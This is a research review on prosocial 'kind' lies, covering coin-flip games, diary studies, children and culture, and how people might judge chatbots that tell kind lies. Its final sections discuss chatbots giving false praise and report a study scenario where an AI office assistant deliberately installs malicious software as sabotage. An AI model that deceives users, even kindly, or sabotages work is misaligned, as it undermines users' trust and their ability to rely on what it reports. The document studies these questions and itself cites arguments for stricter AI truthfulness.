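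The agreement Levine found also applies only to clear cases. She notes that in much of the research, including her own, speakers think a lie is acceptable and listeners don't. They disagree most when the speaker has to guess what the listener wants, and when the speaker could say nothing.

### Lies that presume to know what someone wants

A lie told under the unnecessary-harm rule is paternalistic whenever the liar has to guess how useful the truth would be. Chicago Booth contrasts telling a bride that she looks beautiful on her wedding day with saying the same to a friend who is trying on an unflattering outfit. Most people agree that the lie benefits the bride, but they may disagree about whether it benefits the friend, who might be better off not wearing the outfit.

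Lupoli and colleagues studied how people react to such lies in seven experiments with 2,260 participants. Five of the experiments were games and two used stories. The games are useful here because the participants themselves were deceived. The experiments also form a chapter of Lupoli (2018), *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*.

Each participant was the receiver in a coin-flip game like the earlier ones, with a computer secretly playing the sender. In the first three experiments, participants called heads or tails after reading the sender's message, and whether they were right determined which of two prizes they could win. In later experiments, the message itself determined the prize. Afterwards, participants learned whether the message was true and what the prizes had been. From the second experiment on, they also knew that the sender earned nothing either way.

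The prizes determined whether a lie was paternalistic. In some versions, the two prizes had been about equally attractive in earlier tests, so a sender who lied was guessing which one the participant would prefer. In others, the lie gave the participant two lottery tickets instead of one, which anybody would want. The table shows how participants rated the sender's moral character on a seven-point scale.

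| Study and participants | Prize after one message or the other | Sender who lied | Sender who told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (192) | 50% chance of $1, or 25% chance of $2.25 | 3.62 | 4.94 |
| 1 (same study) | One lottery ticket, or two if the sender lied | 4.54 | 3.99 |
| 2 (189) | Chance of a $25 gift card for McDonald's, or for Whole Foods | 3.50 | 5.26 |
| 3 (534) | Chance of $10 today, or $30 in three months | 3.67 | 5.40 |
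| 3 (same study) | One lottery ticket, or two if the sender lied | 4.70 | 4.50 |
| 5 (528) | Chance of $17.50 today, or $30 in three months | 4.52 | 5.28 |

When the sender had to guess, the liar scored about 0.8 to 1.8 points lower than the truth-teller. The researchers swapped the prizes for half the participants, so the liar's low scores can't be due to lies always leading to the worse prize. When the lie doubled the participant's tickets, the liar scored slightly higher than the truth-teller, but the difference was borderline significant in Study 1 and not significant in Study 3.

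The reversal was partly due to more favorable judgments of the truth-teller. In Study 1, when the benefit became guesswork, the liar's score fell by 0.92 and the truth-teller's rose by 0.95. Participants had marked the truth-teller down for depriving them of a ticket. In the Number Game, observers similarly thought less of an honest sender who could have helped someone by lying.

In Study 3, the researchers also asked participants why they objected to the paternalistic liar. Participants doubted that the sender had been trying to do what was best for them, felt that the lie violated their autonomy, and thought the sender had misjudged which prize they wanted. Doubt about the sender's intentions was most strongly associated with the low character ratings. However, the researchers measured each reason with a single question after the character ratings, so participants may have thought badly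 of the sender first and found reasons afterwards.

Participants also liked their prize less if they got it through a lie. In Study 4, 223 people told the researchers in advance whether they preferred $10 immediately or $30 in three months. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the prize averaged 5.49 after an honest message and 4.65 after a lie. The drop was about as large for people who received the prize they preferred as for those who did not, so even a correct guess about what someone wants may not excuse the lie. But getting the preferred prize affected satisfaction more than honesty did, raising the average from 4.33 to 5.70.

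Explaining the lie helped only a little. In Study 5, some senders added a note saying they were trying to get the participant the outcome they thought she would want. Participants could then take away up to $10 of the sender's possible bonus, without gaining anything themselves. They took $1.97 on average from liars and $1.23 from truth-tellers, and the note had no detectable effect on the amount taken. The note did raise ratings of the sender's character from 4.31 to 4.74, contrary to Chicago Booth's report that an explanation didn't improve the liar's moral standing.

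The games may exaggerate how much people resent paternalistic lies in ordinary life. The two prizes were equally attractive, so a participant could see no obvious reason for anyone to lie to her. In a separate pilot study with 148 senders, the 44 who lied tended to agree that they had chosen the message in the receiver's best interest, but participants in the main experiments saw only the false message and the prizes. A patient who receives an overly hopeful prognosis, by contrast, can see why the doctor might have lied. Still, according to Chicago Booth, the findings extended to political and medical scenarios, so they don't seem to depend entirely on the unusual coin-flip game.

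Speakers can avoid some of the guesswork by asking listeners what they want. Lupoli considers a lie less paternalistic the more the liar knows about the listener's wishes. If Maya had told her colleague that she wanted only encouragement after the talk, he would be assuming much less when he praised it. Levine starts her lab meetings by asking the students presenting what kind of feedback would help and what they can still change. She hasn't tested such conversations directly, and she told Hidden Brain that being asked can itself feel like pressure. An adviser in graduate school used to ask her whether she wanted the truth, and she felt she had to say yes.

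### Lying or saying nothing

A speaker can also avoid both lying and causing pain by withholding the truth. Levine and Munguia Gomez (2020), in *“I’m Just Being Honest.” When and Why Honesty Enables Help Versus Harm*, describe omission as a possible moral compromise when honesty would be harmful.

*The surprising costs of silence* (Levine, Hart and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants that compared speakers' and listeners' judgments. Speakers often thought that leaving information out was more ethical than telling a prosocial lie, while listeners often thought the lie was more ethical. The researchers attribute the difference to self-centered judgment. Speakers focus more on the downsides of deception for themselves, such as guilt at breaking a moral rule, and listeners focus more on whether the deception helps or harms them.

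Levine has found the same disagreement between doctors and patients. She told Hidden Brain about studies in which a patient has a bad but uncertain prognosis. The doctor can explain the prognosis and the uncertainty, say nothing until more is known, or claim that the outlook is better than it is. Both doctors and patients considered full honesty the most ethical choice. Doctors ranked silence second, while patients preferred false hope to no information.

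Levine thinks patients hold this view because silence leaves people to imagine the worst. She had experienced this herself during an ultrasound when she was 40 weeks pregnant. The technician stopped at one spot on the image, and when Levine asked if everything was okay, the technician said only that the doctor would talk to her. While she waited, Levine had no idea what was wrong or how serious it was. The doctor later explained that there was fluid in the baby's kidneys.

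In her story, Levine noticed the technician's silence. If the technician had kept moving and talking, Levine might not have known there was anything to fear, and the omission would have spared her an anxious wait. The preference for false hope may therefore be weaker when patients don't realize the doctor is holding something back.

The doctors and patients both preferred honesty to false hope, which also seems to conflict with the community standard that permits lies to people near death. This may be because many patients with a bad prognosis still have decisions to make about treatment, money or how to spend their time. The truth is far more useful to them than to a patient with only hours to live, so the unnecessary-harm rule would favor telling them.

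### Friends, colleagues and leaders

Levine told Hidden Brain that people look for kindness in some relationships and honesty in others. She goes to colleagues who won't spare her feelings when she wants someone to challenge a manuscript, but may go to a friend or relative when she needs encouragement for a new project, even if they both have doubts about it. In her view, neither approach is more moral, and people appreciate whoever gives them what they were looking for.

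This fits the unnecessary-harm rule, because people tend to take work to critics while they can still improve it. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in relationships, where people weigh the possible harm of honest information against its benefits. But Levine supports her claim about friends and colleagues with examples from her own life, which can't show how much the relationship itself matters. Her friend may hear about the project at a different stage from her colleagues, or may know less about it. A stronger test would give participants the same bad news at the same moment and change only who delivers it.

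People seem to value a leader's public commitment to honesty even if the leader doesn't keep it. Levine described a study led by Elizabeth Huppert in which each participant judged one of two people who told the same lie. One had said beforehand that lying is always wrong, and the other had said that it is sometimes wrong. On average, participants judged the first person more moral and were more willing to trust them, although the lie had exposed that person as a hypocrite. This was true even of participants who believed that lying is sometimes ethical.

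Levine again suggests that people want to avoid harmful lies, and someone who condemns all lying may tell fewer of them. The result held for both political candidates and anonymous strangers in the laboratory, so it doesn't show that people hold leaders to a special standard.

Levine also gives a real case in which leaders' deception backfired. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American health officials told the public they didn't need masks, partly because they feared panic and a shortage for hospital staff. They reversed the advice within weeks. In Levine's view, the lack of openness badly damaged trust in public health. The case resembles a paternalistic lie because officials assumed that people couldn't handle the facts. The example is imperfect because the advice was meant to protect health workers as well as the people who received it.

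### What scenario ratings can't show

Like participants in the economic games, readers of a story usually know why someone lied and whether it helped, but the people in the story would have to work this out. A reader of the story about the employee's wedding can easily believe that the manager is protecting her weekend, while the employee, when she finds out, might suspect him of avoiding an unpleasant conversation. The coin-flip experiments suggest that her suspicion could be strong, because participants doubted the liar's intentions even when they knew the liar earned nothing by lying.

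Speakers also know less than people reading the scenarios do. Maya's colleague can apply the unnecessary-harm rule only if he knows how badly criticism would hurt her and what she could do with it. In experiments with real money, Levine and Munguia Gomez found that people sometimes avoid information about how their honesty will affect others, even when they have nothing to gain from being honest. Levine now teaches her children that honesty is the best policy. She told Hidden Brain that it is better to tell the truth when one shouldn't than to tell the wrong lie.

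Ratings made in advance are also weak evidence of how people feel when they discover a lie. One of Levine's participants said that if a negligent driver killed her dog, she would rather hear that it had died peacefully in its sleep. But if she learned the truth a year later, she would feel the pain of the dog's death and also know that her parents or friends had deceived her.

Most scenarios also describe a single lie, so they can't show what happens when two people follow the rule for years. Levine and her husband, for example, have an informal understanding that she wants his honest opinion of her clothes at home, where she can still change, but wants to hear that she is beautiful once they are out. Because of this understanding, his compliment at a restaurant tells her almost nothing about the outfit, though she may still enjoy hearing it.

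## Evidence from everyday life, childhood and different cultures

Most of the experiments above examine one lie, told by a stranger or by a character in a story. Outside the laboratory, people lie repeatedly to friends and relatives who remember the lies, and they learned as children which lies count as kind. The evidence about these lies comes mostly from diaries, surveys and studies of children. It is messier than the experimental evidence, and much of it is self-reported by the liars.

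### A week of lies

In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 college students and 70 people from the local community to keep a diary for a week. Participants recorded every conversation of ten minutes or more and every lie they told, including what they said, to whom and why. Any intentional attempt to mislead counted as a lie, even a gesture or a true but misleading statement, but a routine "fine" in reply to "How are you?" did not.

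The students reported about two lies a day, or roughly one in every three conversations, and the community members reported about one a day, or roughly one in every five conversations. A typical person probably lies less than these averages suggest. Serota (2021) describes a later survey of 1,000 American adults who told an average of 1.65 lies a day. About 60% had told no lies that day, and about 5% had told half of all the lies.

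DePaulo and Kashy (1998), in *Everyday Lies in Close and Casual Relationships*, report that both groups' diaries recorded about twice as many lies told for the liar's own benefit as for someone else's, but in conversations between two women the two kinds were about equally common. The self-serving lies were mostly attempts to look better or avoid embarrassment, and few were about money. People who lied about their feelings usually claimed to like something more than they did. About 25% of the students' lies exaggerated a positive feeling, and only 3% exaggerated a negative one. One participant told a woman having chemotherapy that she looked well, to avoid worrying her.

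Prosocial lies may have been even rarer than these figures suggest. DePaulo and colleagues counted a lie as other-oriented if it helped anyone but the liar, so their count includes a participant's lie about a price per square foot, told to make money for the company. They also relied on the liars' own explanations, and someone who wanted to avoid an awkward scene may sincerely say that she was sparing a friend's feelings. But people can easily forget to write down polite lies they tell out of habit, so the figures may also be too low.

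In the diaries, participants also told fewer lies per conversation to people they felt close to. But their lies to friends and best friends were more often for the other person's benefit than for their own, while their lies to acquaintances and strangers were more often for their own benefit. Lies to people they were close to were also discovered more often. The economic games, which test kind lies between strangers, therefore study them in a less typical setting.

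The diaries can't show whether a kind lie helps or harms a friendship. Participants found conversations that included a lie less pleasant and less intimate than others, but either the lie may have spoiled the conversation or an awkward conversation may have prompted the lie. People with more satisfying same-sex relationships told relatively more lies for others' benefit. Kind lies may have strengthened their friendships, or these people may have had more friends whose feelings they wanted to protect. The diaries also contain only the liar's side, so for each lie, the liar had to guess how the other person would have felt on hearing the truth.

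Doctors also report softening the truth. In a 2009 survey of 1,891 American physicians by Iezzoni and colleagues, just over half said that in the past year they had described a prognosis more positively than the facts warranted, while about a tenth said they had told a patient something untrue. The gap suggests that many doctors didn't regard an overly hopeful prognosis as a falsehood, perhaps because they had only stressed the better possibilities. The survey doesn't show whether the patients wanted their prognosis softened.

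### How much people expect the truth to hurt

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, tested whether people correctly predict the effects of honesty. The researchers defined honesty as "speaking in accordance with one's own beliefs, thoughts and feelings", according to Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*. They randomly assigned some participants to be completely honest in every conversation for three days, others to be kind, and a third group only to be conscious of how they communicated. Further participants imagined following one of these instructions and predicted what the three days would be like.

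People expected honesty to make them less happy than kindness or careful communication would, and to strain their relationships. Participants who spent three days being honest enjoyed it more, felt more connected to other people and did less damage to their relationships than predicted. Predictions about kindness and careful communication did not show the same error.

People who have just been blunt with their family may misjudge how the family took it, so Levine and Cohen ran two laboratory experiments that also measured the listener's reaction. Participants talked with someone close to them, honestly discussing personal and potentially difficult questions in one experiment and giving negative feedback in the other. Speakers again overestimated how badly the listener would react.

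Under the unnecessary-harm rule, people accept a lie if the truth would hurt the listener without helping. If they overestimate the hurt, they will approve of some lies that prevent very little harm. Some of the approval in the scenario studies may therefore come from this mistake, and people who corrected it might approve less without changing their moral views. People may not learn to correct it from experience, because someone who tells a kind lie never sees how the listener would have taken the truth.

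The error can't explain everything, though. In the Number Game, participants knew that the truth would cost the receiver exactly a dollar, and they still preferred the altruistic liar to the selfish truth-teller. Levine and Cohen's main result compares honesty with people's expectations of it, and honesty can go better than expected but still be less pleasant than a kind lie. Three days is also a short time for damage to appear, and participants told to be honest could still avoid the subjects they most dreaded. The laboratory listeners all had a close relationship with the speaker, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

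Similarly, Le and Chopik conclude in later work on relationships that people are reluctant to share negative news or feedback even with those close to them, partly because they overestimate how much it will hurt. Le et al. (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, argue that this misconception may discourage honesty that would have helped the relationship. As their title suggests, couples seem to benefit from seeing each other as honest even when they are wrong, so a kind lie that nobody discovers might do them little harm.

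People's choices also depend on how much they think the truth will hurt. In *I Like the Food You Made!*, Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues (2022) showed 455 US residents a photograph of a dish that had gone badly wrong. Participants read a description of the cook and chose whether to tell the cook that the dish looked nice or that it did not. The researchers said they would pass the answer on. The table shows how many chose the false praise.

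| | Cook handles failure well | Cook handles failure badly |
|---|---|---|
| Cook wants to improve | 36% | 59% |
| Cook doesn't want to improve | 40% | 50% |

Participants lied more to cooks who took failure badly, as the unnecessary-harm rule predicts. The rule also predicts fewer lies to cooks who wanted to improve, because they could use the criticism, but there was no sign of this. Overall, 47% lied to the cooks who wanted to improve and 45% to those who didn't. Cantarero and colleagues suggest that participants may not have wanted to discourage a motivated cook. The wording may also have mattered, since the truthful comment, "The dish does not look nice", gave cooks no help in making a better one.

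Participants saw the false praise as a lie and not just as politeness. They rated it 5.40 on a seven-point scale of how far each statement was a lie, and rated the truthful criticism 2.31.

### Children's judgments

Children distinguish kind lies from harmful ones at an early age. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, cite earlier studies in which children as young as three or four rated prosocial lies more positively than antisocial ones. Ratings of prosocial lies rose as children got older. But someone who tells a prosocial lie is also being kinder than someone who tells an antisocial one, so a child may rate the prosocial lie more positively and still think the liar should have told the truth.

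Children start telling polite lies at about three or four. In a common test, an experimenter gives a child a disappointing present and asks whether the child likes it. Some children of that age say yes to the experimenter and then tell their parents that they don't like it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of helpful lie with 109 preschoolers in China. Each child hid a prize under one of two cups. An experimenter then asked where it was and always looked where the child pointed. If the experimenter missed the prize, it went to another child who couldn't be there. Over ten rounds, three-year-olds pointed to the wrong cup 1.7 times on average, four-year-olds 5.0 times and five-year-olds 6.7 times. Among children of the same age, those who better understood that other people can hold false beliefs told more of these lies, as did those who were better at naming a character's feelings.

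These lies helped an absent child and disadvantaged the experimenter, so they weren't prosocial in the sense of benefiting the person deceived. Misleading the other player is also the way to win at hide-and-seek, so the older children may have been either kinder or better at the game.

### Modesty lies

In China, children also learn that it can be good to understate their success. For example, a parable in the official third-grade language textbook warns against boasting. Ma and colleagues tested whether this lesson makes people view someone who lies out of modesty more favorably.

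The participants were 97 Chinese children, mostly aged 6 to 11, and 49 college students. They first read about two characters who each got two of four test questions right, while their classmates got all four right. One character reported the score truthfully and the other claimed a perfect score. In a second story, the classmates got every question wrong. One character again reported two correct answers, and the other claimed to have got none. After each story, participants answered several questions by choosing one of the two characters. The table gives the estimated odds of choosing the truth-teller.

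| Question | When the liar boasted | When the liar was modest |
|---|---|---|
| Who is warmer? | 14.7 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Who is more competent? | 4.9 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Whom would you rather spend time with? | 16.9 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| Whom would you rather learn from? | 4.6 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |

Modesty made the liar seem much less cold, but participants still favored the truth-teller on every question. The preference was weaker among those who recognized that the liar was the more modest of the two. Most adults (90%) recognized this, but only 56% of the children did. When asked which character deserved more praise, 69% of the children chose the truth-teller, while the adults split almost evenly.

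Participants had read about the boastful liar first, which might have affected how they judged the modest one. Ma and colleagues therefore gave only the modesty story to a new group of 76 children and 49 adults. They also preferred the truth-teller, and again this preference weakened when they recognized the modesty. But neither the children nor the adults clearly favored either character when asked whom to praise.

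These results differ from those of the economic games, in which a kind liar seemed more benevolent than a selfish truth-teller. One reason may be that nobody in Ma's story clearly gained from the lie. The modest character might have lied to spare the feelings of classmates who had failed, but the story didn't give that motive, and participants may have suspected another. The honest character also did nothing selfish, so the comparison is closer to the one between generous liars and generous truth-tellers in the Number Game, where participants also preferred honesty.

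Participants preferred the truth-teller to the modest liar both as a companion and as a source of information. In the games, by contrast, people trusted a prosocial liar with money but not with information. If anything, the preference for the truth-teller was stronger for companionship, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Participants also had to pick one character even if they liked both equally.

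### Comparisons between countries

Studies comparing countries have looked mostly at this kind of modesty. *Everybody Else Is Doing It* (Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues, 2014) summarizes studies by Lee and colleagues that asked Chinese and Canadian participants about people who lied about their own good deeds. Chinese children judged these lies more positively than Canadian children did, and the difference was larger among older children. Chinese adults also rated these false statements positively and did not consider them lies, unlike Canadian adults.

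The gap widens as children get older, which suggests that they learn the standard from their culture. But someone who denies having done a good deed is mainly managing her own reputation, and the listener may gain nothing. The difference therefore doesn't show that Chinese people would be more tolerant of false praise for a bad meal.

There is less evidence on lies that spare feelings. Cantarero and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which people found prosocial lies more acceptable than selfish ones. They also cite early findings that people in individualistic cultures may prefer blunt truth to a prosocial lie more strongly than people elsewhere. In Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, Schweitzer says, from observation rather than measured comparison, that lying is common in Japan because people there greatly value avoiding conflict, and that Japanese has polite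 phrases that people repeat whether or not they are true.

Mann and colleagues' own study covered far more countries. The sample was 1,687 pairs from 94 countries, each made up of a student from an online course in behavioral economics and a friend or relative. Participants rated how likely they were to tell various small lies, from 0 (not at all likely) to 10 (extremely likely). The students' ratings averaged 6.3 for outright prosocial lies, such as telling a friend that her dull birthday party was lovely, and 3.0 for outright selfish lies. The friends and relatives gave similar answers.

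These answers seem to conflict with the American diaries, in which self-serving lies were twice as common. People may have more occasions to lie for themselves, or they may admit to kind lies more readily in a survey. Friends and relatives also resembled each other slightly in their willingness to tell prosocial lies, even when they weren't biologically related. They may have influenced each other, or people may choose friends who already share their standards.

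The finding that people in 94 countries are willing to tell kind lies doesn't show how they judge someone who tells one. The main experiments on that question, the Number Game and the trust games, recruited participants in the United States or online. The diaries, the physician survey and the experiment with the failed dishes were also American. The Number Game would be fairly easy to repeat elsewhere, because its payoffs make the liar's motive clear without a story that people in different countries might interpret differently.

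## Reasons to judge machines more strictly, equally or more leniently

An experimenter could rerun the Number Game with a chatbot as the sender, keeping the messages and the receiver's payoffs the same. Existing research gives reasons to expect people to judge the chatbot more strictly than a human sender, but also reasons to expect equal or more lenient judgments.

| Prediction | Reason for it | What an experiment should find |
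|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | People apply human social rules to machines that talk | A kind lie changes a machine's ratings as much as a person's |
| Leniency | People want machines to serve the greater good, or think machines have no intentions | People object less to the machine's lie and blame it less |
| Strictness | People judge machines by results and generalize from one machine to others | A kind lie that goes wrong counts more against the machine, and against other machines |

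To test any of these, a study needs an honest human and an honest machine as well as a lying human and a lying machine. Suppose participants rate an honest guest 6 for warmth and a lying guest 5, and rate an honest chatbot 4 and a lying chatbot 3. The lying chatbot has the lowest score, but lying lowered each speaker's rating by one point. These participants rate chatbots as colder than people whether or not they lie. Only a larger or smaller drop for the chatbot than for the guest would show that they judge a machine's lie by a different standard.

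### Social rules for machines that talk

The case for equal treatment goes back to experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s. In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who typed their ratings into the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used another computer or pen and paper. They seem to have been polite to the machine, so some may have told it a white lie.

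Nass proposed that a machine that uses words and takes turns triggers people's social habits, whether or not they believe it has feelings. *Social Robots and Society* describes a similar tendency to respond to robots as if they had human qualities, and notes that ethics researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. If people judge liars by the same habits, we would expect a host to find a chatbot's false praise as kind as a guest's, and to trust the chatbot's next compliment as little as the guest's.

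Habits influence people most when they don't stop to think. Someone chatting with a machine may follow habit, but someone who reads a story about an AI assistant and then has to say whether it "has good intentions" will probably think about what the assistant is. People are therefore more likely to treat machines and humans equally in live conversations than in scenario studies.

### The greater good and missing intentions

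In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, in which either a person or a robot could sacrifice one life to save several. Participants expected the robot, more than the person, to make this sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more than the person for not making it.

Someone who wants a robot to break the rule against killing in order to save lives may also want it to lie in order to spare someone pain. They might even blame a robot for telling a hurtful truth, as observers of the Number Game judged honest senders less favorably when they could have helped by lying. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on machines that plan alongside people, cites user studies in which ordinary people seemed open to a machine's lie if it was guaranteed to improve the team's performance, though few kind lies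 come with that guarantee. According to the book, a human teammate may well judge a machine more harshly for a deliberate lie that backfires than for an honest mistake.

People may also be lenient because they don't think a machine meant to do wrong. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) compared moral wrongs by AIs that people had reported from real life with nearly identical versions rewritten to have human culprits. Participants judged the humans' actions more wrong, intentional and blameworthy. A second study found the same, even when participants saw both versions. In written explanations, participants more often treated the AIs as programmed and so as not intending what happened.

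*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes a similar result from Stuart and Kneer, whose 513 participants read about a decision that put other people at risk. When the decision led to harm, participants blamed an AI decision-maker less than a human or corporate one. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human to hold responsible instead of the machine. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports that when a robot deceives someone unacceptably, people usually blame third parties such as developers.

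Even people who don't blame a machine may stop believing it. People don't blame a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high, but they stop using it. A host could think that a chatbot did nothing wrong by falsely praising his sauce and still never ask it about food again.

### Results, and what one machine does to the reputation of others

The best-known evidence that people judge machines more strictly comes from César Hidalgo, who ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged events described as the action of either a person or a machine. In one scenario, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave. In another, a warning system fails to alert a coastal town to a tsunami. Participants were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when someone got hurt, Hidalgo writes in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*.

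Hidalgo's team then built a statistical model that predicts how wrong participants considered an action from how harmful and how intentional they thought it was. Hidalgo concludes that people "judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." When a person acted, wrongness rose with harm multiplied by intention. If an event scores 8 out of 10 for harm, the product is 8 if she caused it by accident and scores 1 for intention, but 72 if she meant it and scores 9. When a machine acted, wrongness rose almost entirely with harm.

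This pattern doesn't always make people stricter with machines. It could also explain why Wilson and colleagues found the opposite of what Hidalgo found in accidents. Wilson and colleagues' participants thought the human culprits had acted on purpose, and in Hidalgo's model a bad intention counts heavily against a human but hardly at all against a machine.

If the model extends to kind lies, the outcome should matter more when a machine tells them. Participants in the Number Game gave human senders about the same ratings whether their lies worked or failed. A chatbot should get lower ratings when its lie fails than when it works. Similarly, a host who serves the salty sauce to his new in-laws because of false praise may forgive a guest who meant well, but would give a chatbot little credit for the same intention. The model may not extend to lies, because Hidalgo's clearest examples are accidents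 and lies are deliberate.

Manoli and colleagues tested whether one machine's wrongdoing lowers people's opinion of other machines. They ran two experiments, registering their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the first, 720 participants read about an office assistant, described as a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant disrupted everyone's work by deliberately installing malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, for example by doing something illegal, and how likely assistants of that kind were to do so in general.

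The second experiment had 684 participants and used the same story, but it gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans. The table shows the average ratings of each group on a seven-point scale, where a higher score means participants thought immoral behavior more likely.

| Group | After ordinary behavior by one member | After sabotage by one member |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
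| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, sabotage made participants more suspicious of both kinds of assistant. Suspicion rose slightly more for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, one bad AI made participants more suspicious of all AIs, while one bad human barely changed their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They also cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues that found the same pattern for ordinary errors. An algorithm's mistake in running a welfare program affected people's views of other algorithms more than a human's mistake affected their views of other people.

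"Double standard" is a strong term for these results. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally. They also rated the AI saboteur slightly less immoral than the human one (5.17 against 5.58). The paper states that participants in the first experiment judged the chatbot saboteur more harshly than the human, but the averages it reports show the opposite (4.53 against 5.30). Because the second experiment changed the name, the size of the group and the number of groups that participants rated, it can't show which change made the difference.

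Participants may also have had good reason to generalize more from one AI than from one human. They have met thousands of people, so they learn little about humanity from one more saboteur, but they have seen few AIs do anything clearly right or wrong. Generalizing from a chatbot's kind lie could be even more reasonable. The chatbot that praised the sauce probably gives many other people similar praise, because they consult the same program, whereas a guest's lie about the lamb reveals nothing about other guests.

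### The missing-care prediction

The three predictions apply to many kinds of wrongdoing. The results for human liars suggest a fourth that is specific to kind lies, but the studies described so far do not test it.

A kind lie makes a person less credible because she said something false, but it makes her seem warmer only if the listener believes that she can care about him. A chatbot that tells a kind lie should also lose credibility, since the lie is equally good evidence that it says false things. But it should gain little warmth, because someone who thinks chatbots don't care about anyone won't take the lie as a sign of care.

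The Number Game gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In its second study, lying lowered a sender's moral character rating by about one point, and a generous motive raised it by about one and a half. If people penalized a machine's lie as much as a human's but gave its motive only about two-thirds as much credit, the generous liar would lose its lead over the selfish truth-teller. With half the credit, the liar would score about a quarter of a point lower than the truth-teller. If people also penalized the lie less because the machine had no intention to deceive, the liar might keep its lead.

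The trust experiments suggest a clearer test. People were more willing to hand money to a partner who had told kind lies than to an honest one, but less willing to rely on the liar's word. Kind lies should bring a chatbot less extra money than they bring a person, or none, but should still make people less willing to rely on its word. A chatbot has no use for money, so the experimenter would have to change the game, perhaps by letting the chatbot either return the money or keep it for the company that runs it.

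A chatbot can't make a sacrifice for the listener either, but that probably matters less, because participants in the Number Game gave helpful lies similar ratings whether or not they cost the liar anything.

### Whether people see chatbots as kind or honest

The missing-care prediction assumes that people don't think chatbots care, but people's ratings of a chatbot's kindness depend on how others describe it and how it behaves. In *Just like a Human?*, Plagge and Jucks (2025) gave university students different descriptions of a chatbot. Calling it more or less kind changed how warm and benevolent the students thought it was, but using humanlike rather than technical language made no significant difference.

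Warmth may add little to people's trust in a chatbot. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people, most of them young, talk to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more or less warm and more or less competent. On a seven-point scale, going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.31 points, while going from the coldest to the warmest raised it by only 0.60. Warmth did more to make the chatbot seem human, raising that rating by 1.31 points.

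For the remaining participants, the researchers varied two kinds of empathy. Participants trusted the chatbot about half a point more when it showed that it understood the user's state of mind, but no more when it seemed to share the user's feelings. These results fit the idea that showing care does little to make people trust a machine, but a general trust rating doesn't distinguish trust in its kindness from trust in what it says.

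*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao in which 447 participants in China chatted about stress with a chatbot that was either warm, with caring phrases and emojis, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave its opinion on a moral dilemma, and participants separately rated its competence, benevolence, integrity and capacity for moral feeling. A warm style did not by itself make the chatbot seem more capable of moral feeling. Participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more caring and trustworthy when the stakes were low, but they attributed more feeling to the formal one when lives were at stake, especially if it recommended harming one person to save more.

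People might give a friendly chatbot some credit for a kind lie about a bad haircut, because little is at stake, but less credit for a lie about a prognosis.

Manoli and colleagues also asked participants how likely an assistant was to do good things, such as saving someone at its own risk. In the first experiment, the human assistant who had done nothing wrong scored 5.08 and the equivalent chatbot 4.45. The gap was smaller in the second experiment (4.97 against 4.71). When participants rated whole groups after reading about ordinary behavior, AIs scored higher than humans (4.95 against 4.44). People evidently think AIs can act well. But they can expect a well-designed machine to rescue someone without believing that it cares about that person. Similarly, a participant who calls a chatbot "warm" may only mean that it sounds friendly.

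It is therefore safer to predict that a machine's kind lie will earn less warmth than a person's, rather than none.

### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Whether machines ought to tell kind lies is a separate question from how people react to them. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Truthful AI* that AI systems should be held to a higher standard of truthfulness than people. They would prohibit "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard doesn't depend on what a system believes or intends, so it avoids the dispute over whether machines can lie, and it would cover false praise even when it is kind.

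One argument for judging machines more strictly is that the pressures that keep people fairly honest work poorly on machines. Laws against falsehoods often require an intention to deceive, and a company can claim that it never meant its system to lie. People who lie can lose friends and damage their reputations, but those consequences may not deter an AI system. A company that wants to deceive customers usually needs employees to tell the lies, and one of them may report it. Using an automated system removes that risk. Weak accountability is more dangerous when one system can tell personalized lies to millions of people.

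Evans and colleagues also expect high standards to be easier to meet and enforce when they apply to machines. Most people would find it very hard to avoid every white lie and careless error, and checking on them would take constant surveillance. Developers can record what their systems say, test them before release and automate some of the checking. They may eventually build systems that nobody can instruct to lie. People also lose less when a machine can't lie than when they can't lie themselves, because they sometimes need to lie to protect their privacy.

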